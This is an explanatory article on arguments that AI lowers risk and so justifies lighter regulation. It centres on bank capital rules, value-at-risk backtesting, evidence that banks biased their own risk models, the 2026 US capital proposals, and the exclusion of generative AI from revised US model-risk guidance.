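# How claims that AI lowers risk are used to argue for deregulation

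## The argument from lower risk to lighter rules

Governments require railroads to inspect their track, carmakers to fit foot-operated brakes, and makers of the riskiest medical devices to show that a device is safe and effective before they sell it. Companies, trade groups and officials now argue that some rules like these can be relaxed because artificial intelligence (AI) makes the regulated activity safer. They have made this argument about banks, software, railways, cars, aircraft and medicine. Some regulators have agreed, sometimes with conditions, and others have refused.

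The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as computing techniques for tasks that used to require human judgment, such as perception, prediction and autonomous operation. This definition includes both a program that reads scans and a chatbot, and some of the equipment at issue in these disputes is only partly AI. "Relaxing a rule" is just as broad a term, covering any step that reduces what a regulated party must do or show, from repealing the rule to enforcing it less strictly.

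### What the conclusion depends on

In its shortest form the argument runs:

1. A rule exists to limit a risk.
2. AI lowers that risk.
3. So the regulator can relax the rule.

Showing that AI lowers a risk is not enough to justify lighter rules. Building codes still require exits even though smoke alarms lower the risk of dying in a fire. A supporter of lighter rules also has to show that the existing rule adds little once the AI is in place, that the AI will stay in use and keep working, and that the measured risk is the one the rule guards against.

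The rule is redundant if the AI catches every fault that the rule would catch. Otherwise, dropping the rule lets some faults through, however good the AI is at catching others.

AI that lowers risk in a test may not keep doing so. A company that installs it by choice can later switch it off, neglect it or buy a cheaper version, and the AI can lose accuracy when conditions change from those it was trained on. A regulator can guard against this by making the AI a condition of lighter rules, but it loses that option if the rules are repealed outright.

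Serious accidents are rare, so people often use a proxy measure, which counts something other than the harm itself, such as track defects instead of derailments. A system that finds twice as many defects might prevent many more derailments or hardly any, depending on whether the extra defects are the kind that derail trains.

A rule can also have more than one purpose. US law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, which is difficult if they use a machine-learning model that is hard to interpret. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, a think tank's reply to the White House notice, objects that the workarounds for complying do not directly advance the policy's goal, which it takes to be similar approval rates for similarly qualified applicants from different groups. But refused applicants can also use the reasons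 to spot errors in their credit files. A lender might prove that its model is more accurate than its loan officers, and fairer in its approvals, without measuring whether applicants can still spot those errors.

### Four forms of the argument

Supporters put the argument in four ways, and one petition can combine several of them:

- AI does the work the rule required. A railroad offers automated track inspection in place of some visual inspections.
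- AI is safer than what it replaces. A carmaker argues that its driverless car crashes less than human drivers do, and asks to leave out the brake pedal.
- The rule slows down AI that would reduce risk. A tumour-detecting program could improve with each batch of scans, but its maker must wait for a review of every significant change.
- AI or the market corrects itself. A program repairs its own errors, or a faulty product loses its customers, with no regulator involved.

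A company that offers AI to do the required work accepts the rule's aim and proposes another way of reaching it. This is the most modest of the four claims and the easiest to check, since the regulator can compare the machine with the inspectors on the same track. Such proposals are also an accepted part of administrative practice. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) that agencies consider letting parties apply for relief by showing that their conduct will achieve the same purpose as full compliance. Where the purpose is safety, the applicant must usually show an equivalent level of safety, meaning that the new arrangement is at least as safe as the one it replaces.

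"Safer than what it replaces" is a looser claim, because the gain in safety may have little to do with the rule in question. The International Center for Law & Economics lists vehicle standards that it considers obstacles to driverless cars, including one that requires foot-operated brakes and another that requires key locks to prevent theft. A low crash rate is relevant to the brake requirement, but it is not evidence about theft.

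The think tank argues that review of each modification can freeze a diagnostic program at its first and less accurate version. This complaint about delay deserves more attention than it tends to get, because nobody keeps a list of the patients whom a better version would have diagnosed. But an update can also make a program worse, and review is one way to find out. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the US, has partly addressed the complaint. Under guidance it finalized in December 2024, a manufacturer can set out in advance which changes it plans and how it will validate them.

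A self-correction claim holds that a market or an AI system finds and repairs its own errors without a regulator. Gus Hurwitz and Geoffrey Manne, whom the think tank quotes, make the market version of this claim. They argue that a product that fails loses out to its competitors, but a rule has the force of law whether it is good or bad, and no market mechanism removes it. Their example is Amazon Prime, a subscription that would have cost customers little if it had failed. The reasoning works well for faults that buyers can see and that harm the buyers themselves. It is much weaker for a rail passenger who cannot judge the state of the track, and weaker still for people who live beside the railway and never bought a ticket.

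### The four-way comparison

Any claim of lower risk compares one situation with another. The situation that serves as the yardstick is the baseline, and a good part of the quarrel over AI and safety rules is a quarrel about baselines. A four-way comparison brings this into the open. It sets out the risk with and without the AI, each with and without the rule. Here it is with invented figures for accidents per year:

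| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 15 | 9 |
| With the rule | 10 | 6 |

Supporters of relaxation compare the 9 accidents a year with the AI alone to the 10 with the rule alone, so replacing the rule with the AI prevents one accident a year. Opponents compare the 9 to the 6 with both in place, so dropping the rule once the AI is running adds three accidents a year. Both calculations are correct, and more accident data cannot settle which one matters.

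The right baseline depends on what would happen if the rule stayed. If the operator would run the AI anyway, the regulator is choosing between 6 and 9, and the opponents have the right baseline. If the rule would keep the AI out, because it forbids the AI or because the operator cannot afford both, the choice is between 10 and 9, and the supporters have the right baseline. (A regulator may be able to avoid this choice by rewriting the rule so that both can operate.) Official US guidance takes the same approach. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order, directed the budget office to reinstate the 2003 version of Circular A-4, its guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulation. Under that circular, the baseline is the world as it would be without the proposed change, which is 6 where the AI is already in service and 10 where only relaxing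 the rule would bring it in.

The table also shows how two people can describe the same rule in opposite terms. One can say that the AI has partly replaced the rule, which prevents five accidents a year without the AI but only three with it. The other can say that the rule is as effective as before, because it still prevents a third of the accidents.

Whether preventing three accidents a year justifies keeping the rule depends on what the rule costs. Suppose it costs operators $30 million a year, another invented figure. Before the AI arrived, the rule prevented five accidents a year at $6 million each; now it prevents three at $10 million each. If an average accident does $8 million of harm, the rule is no longer worth its cost, and the regulator should relax it even though accidents will rise from 6 to 9 a year. If an average accident does $20 million of harm, the rule still prevents twice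 as much harm as it costs. A supporter of deregulation can therefore accept the opponents' comparison and still win the argument, but only by saying openly that the savings justify more accidents.

Suppose a company had 10 accidents a year under a rule, and has 6 now that it uses AI under the same rule. It can fairly credit the AI with the 40 percent drop, but it can't use the 6 to predict how many accidents it would have without the rule. Suppose that number is 9. The regulator needs to know it, but nobody can observe it while every company still has to comply. This is a real argument for limited trials, and the International Center for Law & Economics makes it: agencies should use waivers and pilot programs to allow AI into service while they gather evidence about its actual risks and benefits. The trials have to be large enough for statistical tests to distinguish a gap as small as 9 against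 10 from chance.

### When the rule really is out of date

The argument can still be sound, because people write rules for the technology they have, and a rule can outlive its use. Federal aviation rules, for example, require a pilot to hold a medical certificate, which serves no purpose when an autonomous system flies the plane. If a rule were useless once the AI was in place, the table would show 9 accidents a year instead of 6 with both the AI and the rule, because complying would prevent nothing. If the rule were harmful, that number would be higher than 9. Suppose a rule forced operators to keep using an inferior version of the AI, and accidents came to 11 a year. Relaxing it would prevent two accidents a year and save the cost of compliance, so even opponents of deregulation should support the change.

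In the White House notice, the Office of Science and Technology Policy makes the general case that most federal rules were written before modern AI, on the assumption that a human decides, explains, supervises and carries the liability, or that a product stays the same after testing. The office also states that the benefits of AI cannot come through "complete de-regulation", and suggests that in many cases agencies can apply a rule flexibly and still serve its purpose.

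That qualification matters because the danger that an outdated rule addressed often remains after the rule is gone. The medical certificate guards against a pilot becoming incapacitated in flight. Software can also fail in flight, from other causes, and someone has to check for those. The better advocates of relaxing rules accept this. The International Center for Law & Economics would have regulators replace the requirement for a steering wheel and a licensed driver with a requirement for proof that the vehicle can hold its lane, avoid obstacles and respond to traffic signals. The center is asking for a different rule, and the practical worry is whether the new rule will be ready when the old one is removed.

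### Ways of relaxing a rule

Regulators can relax a rule in several ways, which differ most in how easily they can be reversed. Repeal removes the rule for everyone, and an agency that wants it back must usually go through rulemaking again. An exemption removes a product or party from the rule's reach, often with limits on number or duration. A waiver permits noncompliance for a set time and under set conditions, so it lapses unless the regulator renews it. Agencies use these terms differently. ACUS, for instance, uses "waiver" where Congress has expressly allowed the agency to excuse someone and "exemption" where that permission is only implicit.

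Regulation can also be loosened without changing the text of a rule. An agency can narrow its guidance, as US bank regulators did when they left generative AI out of their guidance on bank models. It can enforce less, or announce which conduct it will not pursue. The government can also decide not to regulate at all. The International Center for Law & Economics offers commercial spaceflight as the model. In 2004 Congress held off on safety rules for the people on board unless there was a serious incident, but required operators to warn passengers of the risks in writing and get their consent. The think tank cites the industry's growth as a success, including reusable rockets and private space stations, but growth doesn't show that the flights were safe. The model also relies on passengers' consent, which people near a railway line or a driverless car have not given.

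Waivers suit a new technology, but they have drawbacks. ACUS warned that excusing some parties and not others can create actual or apparent bias. It also advised agencies that grant many similar waivers to consider revising the rule, a process that lets the public comment.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would make waivers for AI far more widely available. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations for AI*, companies could apply to the director of the White House science office for relief from any federal agency's rules, for two years at a time and up to ten years with renewals. Applicants would have to show that their product's benefits outweigh its risks. This is easier than showing an equivalent level of safety, since a product could add to the danger and still pass if its other benefits were large enough. In the Senate Commerce Committee's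 statement on the bill, *Sen. Cruz*, Cruz denied that it offers a free pass and pointed to the written agreement that would make each participant responsible for mitigating risks to health or consumers. The Center for American Progress' September 2026 report, *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

### Competition and cost

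Cruz also wants the United States to win the AI race. This is a separate argument, that rules slow American developers while China catches up, and it would stand even if AI made nothing safer. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes secure by dismantling safety oversight in order to dominate AI. He rejects its three premises. The first is that a lead in AI lasts, but he notes that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, too fast for a brief sprint to produce a lasting advantage. The second is that rules seriously slow developers down, and he answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. The third is that the speed gained is worth more to national security than the oversight lost,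 whereas he argues that a race without safeguards spreads dangerous capabilities to everyone, including adversaries. These objections don't address the argument from lower risk, since someone could accept them all and still think that a particular railroad needs fewer track inspections.

The argument that complying with rules costs companies too much money does not depend on AI either. In line with this argument, the executive order of January 2025 requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to eliminate for each new one (Federal Register, 2025). Fox Business' *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* reports that the administration's regulatory plan for 2026 contains 702 deregulatory actions, up from 482 the year before. The repeal of a rule under such a plan is not evidence that anyone found AI had made the rule unnecessary.

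## Banks' own risk models and lower capital requirements

Regulators have accepted this kind of argument for longer in banking than in any other field. Since the 1990s they have let large banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they need, on the grounds that the models measure risk better than a regulator's formula can. The banks' offer was much like the one AI companies make now, to use better tools in return for lighter rules, although nobody called the models AI at the time.

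Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders rather than from depositors and other lenders. A bank that finances $100 million of loans with $92 million of deposits and $8 million of capital can lose $8 million before its depositors are in danger. Shareholders tend to prefer less capital, because borrowing more raises the return on each dollar they put in, and because deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout mean that others would bear part of any very large loss. Regulators therefore set minimum capital requirements.

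The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of bank supervisors from the major economies, agreed on the first international minimum capital requirement for banks in 1988. Its rules, now called Basel I, gave each type of asset a fixed risk weight between 0 and 100 percent and required capital equal to 8 percent of the weighted total. An unsecured loan to a company carried a weight of 100 percent whether the company was thriving or close to failing. A bank could therefore shift its lending towards riskier companies and charge them more interest without holding more capital.

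### Value-at-risk

Basel I covered the risk that borrowers fail to repay. In April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard formula to cover trading losses as well. Banks complained that the formula was inflexible, and the committee revised the proposal to let them use their own models, as FX Markets reported in *Basle Committee Revises Market-Risk Proposals Allowing Use Of Banks' Risk-Measurement Models*. The committee issued the final amendment in January 1996.

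The models estimate value-at-risk, the loss that a set of trading positions should exceed only rarely over a given period. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk is $10 million at 99 percent confidence, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred. The figure is the same whether the loss on that day would be $11 million or $200 million.

A bank calculated its capital requirement by multiplying its ten-day value-at-risk by at least three, a crude allowance for whatever the model missed. Even so, a bank with well-hedged trades could expect to need less capital than under the standard formula, because its model could account for positions that offset each other.

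Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, defended the use of banks' own risk models in *Mr Greenspan discusses financial derivatives and the risks they entail* (Greenspan, 1999). He argued that regulators' formulas are much less accurate than banks' models, and that banks defeat the purpose of the rule by selling assets whose risk the formula overstates and buying assets whose risk it understates. He thought returning to such formulas would be "a major mistake". In the same speech, he warned that models fitted to calm periods underestimate both the chance of extreme price movements and the tendency of different assets to fall together in a panic. To address this, he proposed making banks calculate their losses in hypothetical crises.

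### The backtest

The committee did not simply trust the models. It required a backtest, a comparison of each model's predictions with what then happened, and set out the procedure in the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) ("Basle" is the older spelling):

1. At the end of each trading day, the bank records its one-day value-at-risk at 99 percent confidence.
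2. It compares this figure with the next day's profit or loss. A loss larger than the value-at-risk counts as an exception.
3. Every quarter, it counts the exceptions over the past twelve months, or about 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce 2.5 on average.
4. The count places the model in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines the multiplier.

A model's true coverage is the share of days on which losses really do stay within its value-at-risk. The last three columns below give the chance that a model lands in each zone, depending on its true coverage:

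| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier | 99% coverage | 98% coverage | 97% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.40–3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

These chances follow from the binomial formula. If *p* is the chance of an exception on any one day, and one day's result does not affect the next, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is C(250, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*), where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding up the results for zero to four exceptions gives the chance of landing in the green zone:

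- True coverage of 99 percent: 8.1 + 20.5 + 25.7 + 21.5 + 13.4 = 89.2 percent
- True coverage of 98 percent: 0.6 + 3.3 + 8.3 + 14.0 + 17.7 = 43.9 percent

A model with 98 percent coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it passes almost half the time. An accurate model is only about twice as likely to pass, so passing is weak evidence that a model is accurate. The error also affects capital. If trading results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the correct value-at-risk would be about 14 percent higher than the 98 percent model's.

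The committee acknowledged that no single cut-off would catch most of the bad models without also condemning many good ones, so it created a yellow zone. In this zone, the multiplier rises with the number of exceptions unless the bank can show that its model is sound. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest coverage of 98 percent rather than the intended 99, and raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 adds roughly the 14 percent needed to make up the difference. A bank with a ten-day value-at-risk of $100 million would need $300 million of capital in the green zone, $340 million after five exceptions and $400 million in the red zone. In the most serious cases, the supervisor could forbid the bank to use the model. The backtest was an early mechanism similar to a reversion trigger, which restores the original rule once a measured threshold is crossed.

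If the test used four years of results instead of one, with the green zone set by the same statistical rule, the 98 percent model would pass only about one time in ten. But the regulator would have to wait four years, and by then the bank might have changed both its model and its trades.

A longer test would still miss some problems if all of its years were calm, because a model can predict ordinary days well and be badly wrong about a crash. The backtest counts bad trading days as a proxy for the harm that capital guards against, which is the failure of a bank in a crisis. Exceptions also tend to cluster when markets change suddenly, contrary to the assumption that each day is independent. The backtest has nonetheless lasted, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, in effect since 2022, includes a version for individual trading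 desks.

### Banks' estimates of their own borrowers

The next Basel agreement, Basel II, extended the use of models from trading to lending, a much larger part of most banks' business. From 2007, a bank could keep fixed risk weights or apply to use the internal ratings-based approach. Under this approach, the bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula converts the estimate into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose in a default, how much the borrower would owe at default, and the maturity of the loan.

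*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines the introduction of model-based capital requirements in Germany. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted the new approach, and these made about half of the loans. Regulators had set the formula to require slightly less capital on average, to compensate banks for the cost of building the models. This part of the reduction was an incentive to adopt the models and did not rest on any finding that the loans were safer.

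Banks switched their lending to their own models one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the model for each. A company might therefore have a loan from one bank where the estimate of its default risk determined the capital requirement, and a loan from another where the estimate did not yet affect the requirement. Both banks were estimating the same thing, since a company that defaults on one loan normally counts as being in default on all of them. The only obvious reason for a systematic gap between their estimates was that one bank could hold less capital if its estimate was low.

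For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default rates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected capital requirements than when they did not. This reduced the capital requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The estimates were also lower than actual default rates. If the banks had used the actual rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

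The same banks' estimates for loans that they had not yet moved to the new approach did not have this downward bias, which is evidence against the innocent explanation that the financial crisis took everyone by surprise. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they underestimated, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky. The underestimation was greatest where it benefited banks most, for example when they were short of capital. Behn and colleagues concluded that banks had "optimized" their capital requirements.

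The researchers found that when an existing loan moved to the new approach, the bank's risk estimate stayed about the same. The problem was mainly in new lending. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated actual default rates by more than estimates for loans made in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

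Supervisors had examined each model before approving it, and the bank had to have used it internally for at least three years. These precautions were sensible but did not prevent the problem, because the models' good record came from a time when a low estimate saved the bank no capital. A company that uses AI to qualify for a lighter rule has a similar incentive to make the AI's results look good, so a trial from before the rule changed cannot show how the company will behave afterwards.

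The study covers only corporate loans of at least €1.5 million in one country, up to 2012, but it cites three papers by other researchers that confirm its findings in different settings. It leaves open whether the reform did more good than harm overall, since the banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the others.

The Basel Committee's own review, *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013), was more favorable to the models. It found that up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights between banks came from differences in what the banks held. When 32 banks assessed the same borrowers, they largely agreed on which were riskier, though they differed on how risky those were. This is an advantage over Basel I, which treated almost all companies alike. The agreement is compatible with the German results,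 because banks that all underestimate risk can still rank their borrowers correctly. The ranking helps a bank decide whom to lend to, but the amount of capital it must hold depends on the estimated level of risk.

### Greenspan on markets that correct themselves

Before 2008, the case for lighter financial regulation also relied on the claim that markets correct themselves. Greenspan (1997) argued in *Government regulation and derivative contracts* that no market is truly unregulated, because people who stand to lose money keep watch on those they deal with. In his view, government rules help where this private discipline is weak, but elsewhere they can do harm because people who believe the government is protecting them take less care.

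Greenspan argued that the government did not need to regulate large institutions' private trades in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. These institutions insisted on dealers with high credit ratings, limited how much they risked with each one and took collateral. Their losses from dealer defaults in the United States had been negligible. Greenspan (2005) later made a broader claim in *Risk Transfer and Financial Stability*, a speech about investors outside the banking system. He said that private regulation had generally proved "far better at constraining excessive risk-taking than has government regulation". He made an exception for markets where government guarantees weaken the incentive to be careful.

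Three years later, during the financial crisis, Greenspan, by then retired, testified before a House committee. In *Testimony of Dr. Alan Greenspan* (Greenspan, 2008), he said that those who had relied on lenders' self-interest to protect shareholders, himself especially, were in "shocked disbelief". Firms that packaged risky mortgages into securities had sold the securities so quickly that they saw no reason to check the quality of the loans. The risk models had also failed, because their data generally covered only the previous two decades, which he called "a period of euphoria". If banks had fitted the models to periods of stress, he said, capital requirements would have been much higher.

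When the committee's chairman asked whether he had been wrong, he answered "Partially", according to the U.S. Congress transcript. He said he had been wrong to presume that banks' self-interest made them the best protectors of their own shareholders. But he maintained that derivatives markets were working well, apart from credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults, and he repeated that the loan officers he had known understood their borrowers far better than even the best regulators did.

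He was probably right about the loan officers. The German banks charged riskier borrowers more, so they knew which loans were riskier, but they did not hold capital to match. The weak point in his 1997 argument was the evidence. Negligible losses over several good years could mean that the market disciplined itself or that nothing had yet tested it, and a green result in a backtest is ambiguous in much the same way.

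Greenspan later testified that regulators had a "woeful record" of predicting crises but could still require more capital and collateral, as PBS reported in *Greenspan Defends Fed's Role in Run-Up to Crisis*. Extra capital helps in a crisis that nobody's model predicted. His conclusion fits poorly with capital rules based on forecasts.

### When many banks use similar models

Greenspan's warning about assets that fall together in a panic leads to a problem that no bank can find by testing its own model. The economist Jon Danielsson and his co-authors raised it in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001). A value-at-risk model assumes that the bank's own actions do not affect market prices. This is roughly true when one bank acts alone, but false when many banks respond to the same signal in the same way.

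In a hypothetical example, twenty banks hold similar bonds, and each has a value-at-risk of $10 million and exactly the $30 million of capital that this requires. If bond prices become 50 percent more volatile, each bank's value-at-risk rises to $15 million and its capital requirement to $45 million. The bank can raise $15 million from shareholders, which is slow and expensive in a bad market, or sell a third of its bonds, which brings its value-at-risk back to $10 million. One bank selling has little effect, but if all twenty sell, prices fall and become even more volatile, capital requirements rise again, and the banks have to sell more. This can happen even if each model was accurate until that week and each bank's decision to sell was prudent on its own.

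Fixed risk weights avoid this spiral because they do not rise when markets become volatile, but they can still lead many banks to buy the same assets. Behn and colleagues cite the economist Viral Acharya's argument that low risk weights on mortgage-backed securities attracted so many banks that these securities became a danger to the whole financial system. Replacing the models with a single formula would therefore not guarantee that banks behave differently from one another in a crisis.

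AI could make the problem worse. Banks built their value-at-risk models separately, but the models resembled each other because they used similar methods and data. With AI, many firms might rent the same model from a few suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that widespread use of common models and data could make firms' trading and lending more alike. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2022), by Danielsson, Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann, argues that AI can amplify the financial system's tendency to swing between booms and busts. Both works describe how these effects could arise, but neither measures how often they do. Still, they show why evidence that AI lowers one bank's risk is not enough to justify relaxing a rule that protects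 all banks.

### The output floor and the US proposals of 2026

After the crisis, the Basel Committee kept internal models but limited how much they could reduce capital requirements. Its main tool is the output floor in the Basel III agreement. *Prioritizing Main Street* (Rodríguez Valladares, 2026), a bank risk consultant's testimony to a House committee, gives the floor as 72.5 percent of the result under the standardized approach, which uses the regulators' own risk weights. If the standardized approach produces $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and a bank's models produce $50 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. Its models can therefore reduce its requirement by at most 27.5 percent, however low their risk estimates are. But a bank whose assets really are that safe must also use $72.5 billion, which gives it a reason to replace some of them with riskier ones. Greenspan made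 a stronger version of this objection in 1999.

US law is stricter. After the crisis, Congress passed the Collins Amendment, which forbids regulators to set lower risk-based requirements for large banks than those that generally apply. According to a comment letter by Kress (2026) and others, the largest banks must calculate the ratio of their capital to their risk-weighted assets twice, once under the standardized approach and once under the "advanced approaches", which use the banks' own models. The lower ratio counts, so the advanced approaches can raise a bank's requirement but cannot take it below the standardized one.

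In March 2026 the three federal bank regulators proposed to end this double calculation. According to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), a single new method would replace the advanced approaches for the largest banks. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) would remove internal models for credit risk (borrowers who don't repay) and operational risk (losses from events such as fraud or system failures). Models would keep an important role in trading, where banks could still use them to calculate capital for market risk, with a standardized method as a fallback. These models would use expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, instead of value-at-risk. Expected shortfall distinguishes a bank that would lose $11 million on such a day from one that would lose $200 million.

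Even though models would have a smaller role, the package as a whole would reduce capital requirements. Axios' *Wall Street cops propose new slate of easier big bank rules* puts the reduction at nearly 5 percent for the largest banks and almost 8 percent for the smallest. According to Rodríguez Valladares, the proposal that removes the credit models would by itself raise the largest banks' requirements by 1.4 percent. But a smaller surcharge on banks whose failure would threaten the whole system would lower them by 3.8 percent, and separate changes to the Federal Reserve's stress tests would lower them by another 2.4 percent.

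Supporters' main arguments are about cost and competition. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that excessive requirements limit credit and have pushed lending to less regulated firms, which makes the financial system riskier. American Banker's *Banks make the case for 'single, risk-based' capital standard* describes a letter in which four large regional banks had already asked for a single calculation. The banks called the double calculation redundant and said that clear rules would let them lend more. Bowman's point about less regulated firms is the strongest argument, because a rule that moves risk to those firms may not reduce it.

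Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who voted against the proposals, called the reductions "unnecessary and unwise". Rodríguez Valladares wants regulators to restore the 72.5 percent floor, but the proposals would eliminate banks' credit and operational-risk models, so the floor would matter mainly for trading. The legal objection is more serious. Kress and his co-signers cite the regulators' own figures, which show that the most systemically important banks would have lower risk-weighted assets under the new method than under the standardized approach for smaller banks. They say this violates the Collins Amendment. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell defends the method by arguing that it is itself a generally applicable requirement, because any bank may choose it. If the regulators adopt the rule and someone sues, a court will have to interpret the amendment without deferring to the regulators'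 reading. The court could reverse the change, and so could a new rulemaking.

AI is not part of the case for the proposals. The Federal Reserve does not mention it in its summary, nor do the banks in their reasons reported by American Banker. Rodríguez Valladares cites AI as one of the growing risks that make this a bad time to reduce capital. The regulators dealt with banks' use of AI in their 2026 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss or harm from a wrong or misused model.

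## The exclusion of generative AI from US guidance on bank models

From 2011, US regulators tried to keep banks from relying on bad models mainly through guidance on how to test and oversee them. In April 2026 they replaced that guidance with a narrower version that leaves out generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little human involvement. A trade group for large banks had asked for narrower guidance, arguing that slow reviews kept banks from using AI against fraud and hacking.

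### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The third federal bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

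SR 11-7 covered almost any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into a quantitative estimate. Suppose a bank wanted to use a model to estimate how likely a card payment is to be fraudulent. Its developers would test the model on past payments. A separate group would then validate it by questioning the design, checking the data and comparing the model's predictions with the frauds that occurred. The regulators wanted "effective challenge", meaning that this group needed the expertise and independence to find faults and the influence to get them fixed. After launch, the bank would track how many frauds the model missed and how many honest customers it blocked, and would review the model at least once a year.

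Independence matters because the people who build a model usually want the bank to use it. German banks underestimated default rates when low estimates reduced the capital they had to hold, and a developer whose bonus depends on launching the model has a similar reason to overlook a fault.

Guidance does not have the force of law, but banks had good reason to follow SR 11-7 because examiners used it to assess their risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that SR 11-7 counted as a rule. Agencies have to submit rules to Congress, which can overturn them. The finding gave opponents of SR 11-7 a procedural argument unrelated to AI.

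### The argument that slow approval is itself a risk

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, replied by letter in October 2025 to the White House notice on AI and regulation. PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025) summarizes the argument. The institute said criminals were already using AI to impersonate people with deepfakes and create synthetic identities, which typically combine real and invented personal details. It argued that banks needed to deploy their own AI quickly in response, but that applying SR 11-7 to generative and adaptive AI had delayed new or updated tools by up to nine months. It urged regulators to consider "the risks of not innovating".

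Regulators may well be too cautious, because they get the blame when a bank's AI fails but rarely when it arrives late. Delay also does more harm when attackers adapt quickly, since a tool could be out of date by the time reviewers approve it. The OCC supported part of the premise in May 2026. It reported that AI was increasing the speed and sophistication of cyberattacks on banks, and that banks could also use AI to defend themselves, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026).

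The institute also complained that SR 11-7 did not fit the technology. It said the guidance was designed for deterministic models, which always give the same answer to the same input, and for calculations of capital and liquidity (the cash and easily sold assets that a bank keeps to meet withdrawals). By that reasoning, the guidance should cover AI only when a bank uses it for such calculations. A language model can answer the same question differently each time. Its supplier may also update it often, so a bank that spends nine months validating one version may end up using another.

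The technical point is sound, but the historical claim is doubtful. SR 11-7 lists many activities for which banks use models, including approving loans, valuing securities and managing clients' assets, as well as calculating capital.

The institute had previously viewed the guidance more favorably. In a September 2021 letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Bank Policy Institute (2021) described the guidance as a flexible, risk-based way to handle the risks of AI. In August 2024 the institute told the Treasury that existing requirements "can be and have been effectively applied" to AI. Generative AI was already in wide use by then, so new technology does not fully explain why the institute's view changed. In 2024 it was opposing new AI-specific regulations, and the claim that existing requirements worked supported its case. The American Bankers Association was still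 making that argument in its own reply to the White House. FindKnowDo's *Bankers Urge Principles-Based Approach to AI Regulation; Preemption of State Law* reports the association's view that existing standards, including those on model governance, already address the full range of AI risks.

The Bank Policy Institute also made an argument about competition that did not depend on AI making anything safer. It wanted comparable standards for banks, other lenders and technology firms. It repeated the point in 2026, when it and the Institute of International Bankers told the Financial Stability Board that stricter expectations for banks alone could push activity into less regulated parts of the market.

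### What the regulators changed

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) contains these changes:

- The definition of a model now covers only a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without any such theory behind it.
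- The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may still matter to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models or does unusual business for its size.
- A bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance.
- Generative and agentic AI are out of scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI remains in scope, such as a conventional machine-learning model that scores payments for fraud.

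The statement on non-compliance is a smaller change than it appears, because regulations the agencies adopted in 2021 already limit how examiners can use guidance. The new text refers to those regulations.

SR 26-2 keeps the principle of effective challenge, and validation still generally comes before a model's first use. But a bank with an urgent business need can start using a model before validation is complete, as long as it takes account of the model's limitations, informs the people concerned and considers controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. A sudden wave of fraud would presumably qualify. This exception addresses the complaint about delay more directly than anything else in the document, and it applies to the models the agencies kept in scope.

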